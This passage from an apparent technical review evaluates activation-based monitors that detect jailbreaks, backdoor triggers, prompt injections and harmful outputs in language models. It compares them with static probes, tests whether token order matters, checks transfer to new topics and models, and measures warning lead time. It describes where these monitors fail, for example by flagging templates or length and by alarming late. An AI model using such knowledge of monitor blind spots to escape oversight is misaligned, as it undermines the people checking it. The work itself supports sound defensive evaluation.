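LCF has a higher false-alarm rate. Min and colleagues aimed for 10%, but in the backdoor tests each model's average rate was between 12.5% and 15.7%. If the rate is 15% and one case in 10,000 is bad, only about one alarm in 1,500 would be correct, even if the monitor caught every bad case. LCF withholds the answer after an alarm, so at that rate users would lose about one in seven harmless answers.

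### Comparison with simpler detectors

The closest alternative to a trajectory monitor is a static probe trained on the same activations and labelled examples. The designer should test the probe's latest score, as well as its average and maximum scores over the window. A delay vector of probe scores is worth using only if it outperforms all three.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared the AUROC (in percent) of their trajectory classifier with that of the same probe's final score in 112 combinations of model, training data and test data.

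| AUROC of the static probe | Combinations | Average change from using the trajectory | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 34 | +21.7 points | 0 |
| 70 to 80 | 29 | +6.8 points | 0 |
| 80 or more | 49 | 0.0 points | 14 |

The trajectory classifier seems to offer some protection against a probe that transfers badly to new data. However, a few of its largest gains are over probes that are too inaccurate to deploy. On one data set, the static probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 30.7%, so it usually ranked harmless responses as more harmful than harmful ones. The trajectory classifier scored 80.2%. Reversing the probe's scores would raise its AUROC to 69.3%, which reduces the gain from about 50 points to about 11.

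Better labels may explain much of the rest. The static probe was trained on labelled conversations pasted into a template, while the trajectory classifier was also trained on the model's own behaviour. On the main harmfulness test, AUROC rose from 86.2% with the static probe to 97.6% with the trajectory classifier for Gemma-4-12B, and from 81.7% to 96.1% for Gemma-4-31B. Static probes trained directly on the models' own reasoning and responses reached 96.3% and 93.4%, so most of the improvement did not require a trajectory.

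A faulty baseline can also make a monitor look good. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* reported in its conference abstract that probes using average activations were close to random. Chrabąszcz and colleagues later traced this to rounding. The probe compared two numbers in the thousands that differed by about 1, but the 16-bit format it used can represent numbers of that size only in steps of 8 or more. With 32-bit arithmetic, probes using average activations scored 91.3%, and those using the maximum scored 92.5%. A designer can catch such faults by first testing each baseline on an easy problem it should solve.

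Three language models predicted from the reasoning alone whether the response would be harmful. Their AUROCs were 66% to 88%, below those of most of the probes. But the probes also covered the prompt, and the language models had no training on the labelled examples. A fairer comparison would use a small text classifier trained on the same examples and given the same text as the probes.

The natural baseline for TrajGuard is its own language-model check used alone. Liu and colleagues tested a version that ignores the activations and runs this check every 40 tokens. It had the same false-positive rate as the full system but added 750 milliseconds per answer, compared with 190 for the full system. They do not report how many jailbreaks this version caught, so the clearest benefit of following the activations is less computation.

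EigenTrack's hallucination data need a text baseline for a different reason. Ettori and colleagues paired each passage with its true question to obtain factual answers, and with a random question to obtain hallucinated ones. A classifier could do well by detecting only the mismatch between question and passage, without detecting anything false in the answer. EigenTrack's AUROC for hallucinations was 0.82 to 0.94 with the best type of recurrent network.

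Perplexity and length both take almost no compute. Perplexity is a natural baseline to compare with LCF, since one of the three kinds of jailbreak in LCF's tests adds machine-optimised strings that usually look like gibberish. For prompt injections, Min and colleagues checked length by comparing each clean prompt with the same prompt after an injection. They found that larger increases in length went with smaller increases in score.

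The evidence on length is weaker for the PCA-HMM. Doda found rank correlations between prompt length and score of −0.03 to 0.48 within each group. But the jailbreaks wrap a request in a template, so they are probably much longer than XSTest's short questions, and correlations within each group cannot show how much of the gap between the groups comes from length. Reporting the AUROC of length alone would show this directly.

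Leaving length out of the inputs may not be enough. Chrabąszcz and colleagues removed the token count but kept the number of peaks in the probe's curve, which tends to rise with length. The designer can instead train one classifier on the static score, a text score, perplexity and length, then check whether adding the trajectory features improves its results on new data.

### The order test

A monitor may beat a static probe only because it uses more tokens. To test whether token order matters, the designer can shuffle the readings within each window, retrain the classifier on the shuffled windows, and test it on other shuffled windows. If performance stays the same, the dynamics within the windows contributed nothing.

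For example, suppose a probe's scores are 1, 2, 3 before a harmful statement and 3, 2, 1 before a harmless one. A classifier that sees the order can separate them, but after shuffling it can only guess. If the scores are instead 7, 9, 8 and 2, 1, 3, the average is enough to separate them, even after shuffling.

Three details affect the result:

- Each window needs its own random order. Applying the same rearrangement to every window only relabels the coordinates, and the classifier can learn the new labels.
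- The classifier has to be retrained. One trained on ordered windows may fail on shuffled ones simply because they look unfamiliar.
- Overlapping windows can reveal the order again to a classifier that reads several of them. Shuffling separate blocks of readings before building the windows prevents this.

Shuffling also makes training harder, because the classifier has to learn to ignore position. With few examples, its performance could drop even if order never mattered. Sorting the values in each window from smallest to largest is a useful alternative, since it removes the original order without adding randomness.

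Unlike in the shuffled-text comparison, the model reads the original text, and the designer rearranges only the recorded values.

For some monitors, the formulas already show much of the answer. TrajGuard averages its score over eight tokens after discarding extreme values, and that average is the same in any order. Only the smoothing and the rule about three tokens in a row depend on time. EigenTrack works from the matrix

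C = (1/N) · Σ v(i) v(i)ᵀ

where v(i) is the vector of activations at token i. The sum is also the same in any order, so the recurrent network can learn only from changes between windows. The designer could shuffle the sequence of windows to see whether those changes matter.

The PCA-HMM depends on token order, but perhaps only slightly. If each hidden Markov model stays in its current state with probability 0.95 and switches with probability 0.05, one switch changes the log-likelihood by about 2.9 relative to staying. If harmful and benign prompts also differ by half a standard deviation in each of the 64 numbers, each token adds about 8 to the log-likelihood ratio on average, regardless of order. Order could still matter if the fitted models differ from this example, and Doda did not run the test. Another way to check would be to replace each hidden Markov model with a mixture of two Gaussians,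 which ignores token order.

For probe trajectories, the designer has to shuffle the hidden states before taking the running maximum, which changes the path but keeps its final value. That value is the static probe's score, and shuffling the finished curve would destroy it along with the dynamics. Order may matter more for predicting wrong answers in mathematics than for predicting harm. The most useful features for predicting harm describe where the curve ends, whereas those for wrong answers include how often the curve crosses its own average and how abruptly it changes.

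A monitor that gets worse after shuffling has used the order of the readings, but that order may come from the text. For example, a probe's score might rise through the phrase "Sure, here is how" because of the words. A text classifier that sees word order would then do equally well. The evidence for a delay-embedding monitor would be stronger if the order of the readings still improved its performance among windows with the same recent tokens.

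### New topics, models and kinds of prompt

The designer should hold out whole topics and sources for testing, because answers from the same source resemble each other and a random split can put nearly identical examples in both the training and test sets. Chrabąszcz and colleagues had a related problem in an earlier draft. They trained trajectory classifiers for mathematics on part of each evaluation set and reported the best of three, which made trajectories look better than the static probe. When they trained on one set of problems and tested on another, trajectories gave no improvement for five of the seven models.

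They also left out one category of mathematics problem at a time, such as geometry or algebra. The trajectory classifier beat the static probe in 38 of 49 cases, by 6.3 points on average. After correction for the number of tests, only 8 of the 49 differences were significant, and 7 of those came from one model.

A monitor that measures how unusual an activation is may also flag a harmless but unfamiliar topic. Min and colleagues found that calibrating LCF on general instructions did not carry over to email or questions about code, so each use needed its own clean examples. This would be a problem for a general chatbot, whose users can move from email to code within one conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found that a probe's scores can even reverse during a conversation.

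The style of a prompt needs separate tests, since harmful requests can look harmless and harmless ones can look harmful. Doda tested both cases.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught, final-token probe | Jailbreaks caught, PCA-HMM | False alarms on XSTest, final-token probe | False alarms on XSTest, PCA-HMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
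| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The PCA-HMM did better on both measures, although neither it nor the probe was trained on jailbreaks. Using the probe's highest score over the prompt flagged every jailbreak but also every XSTest question. The test lacks harmless requests placed in the same jailbreak templates. If the PCA-HMM flags those too, it is detecting the template or the length rather than the harmful request.

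TrajGuard's activation score is also sensitive to style. On Vicuna-7B, it triggered the language-model check 0.06 times per ordinary instruction but 0.47 times per XSTest question, nearly eight times as often. A false-alarm rate measured only on ordinary instructions would not show this difference.

A monitor fitted to one model usually cannot be used on another, because their hidden states have different sizes and coordinates. The designer can still test whether the method carries over by choosing every setting on a few models, then fitting the monitor to a new model without changing those settings. TrajGuard did well in a test of this kind, with about 5% of jailbreaks succeeding on Qwen3-32B, a model at least four times as large as the others. An updated version of the same model is an easier test, and a more urgent one if the operator plans to keep the old monitor after the update.

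The designer should count every model on which the monitor failed. Min and colleagues left out one backdoored model from each of two families because those models misbehaved even on clean prompts. Including them raises the success rate of backdoor attacks from 4.2% to 9.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 1.3% to 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B. The exclusions may be reasonable, since LCF assumes that a backdoor stays hidden until it is triggered, but an operator who downloads a model doesn't know whether that assumption holds.

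Even a monitor that passes all these tests may fail once someone optimises a model against it.

### Warning before the harm

An alarm that comes after the harmful text can help a reviewer, but it can't stop a user from reading that text. The designer should mark the first harmful token in each test answer and count how many tokens before it the alarm came. For an agent, the alarm has to come before the harmful action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. As in seizure prediction, the designer has to choose the allowed warning period in advance and compare the alarm's results with those of random alarms at the same rate.

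TrajGuard intercepted jailbreaks an average of 18 to 86 tokens into the answer, depending on the kind of attack. Some answers open with harmless phrases, so 18 tokens may be early enough, but 86 tokens is two-thirds of the 128-token limit in the experiments. Briefly delaying each token before showing it to users would give the monitor more time but would slow replies.

Probe trajectories can give an earlier warning because they follow the reasoning before the response begins. The average AUROC for harm was 90.6% with the prompt and 5% of the reasoning, compared with 94.4% with the prompt and all of the reasoning. The median reasoning length was 592 tokens, so 5% was about 30 tokens. The lead time is impressive, but the result also suggests that much of the information is already in the prompt. Comparison with a classifier that reads only the prompt would show how much the reasoning adds.

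For mathematics, AUROC was already 85.7% after 5% of the reasoning and did not improve as the classifier saw more. At the median length, 5% is about 40 tokens, often before the model has done much calculation. The classifier may therefore be recognising difficult problems rather than mistakes. The designer can check this by comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem. Jones similarly accounted for difficulty and found that the effect of chaos on accuracy disappeared.

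In the harm experiments, a text classifier labeled the finished responses as harmful or harmless. That same classifier would score perfectly as a monitor if it could wait for the whole response, so an activation monitor is worth using only if it detects harm earlier or uses less compute.

A delay-embedding monitor cannot raise an alarm until it has enough tokens to fill a delay vector. With seven readings four tokens apart, that happens at token 25, and averaging or waiting for several alarms in a row adds further delay. Estimating a correlation dimension takes hundreds of tokens, and many answers end before then. An operator could still use the dimension to decide which finished answers to review, but an alarm meant to interrupt the model has to work from short delay vectors.
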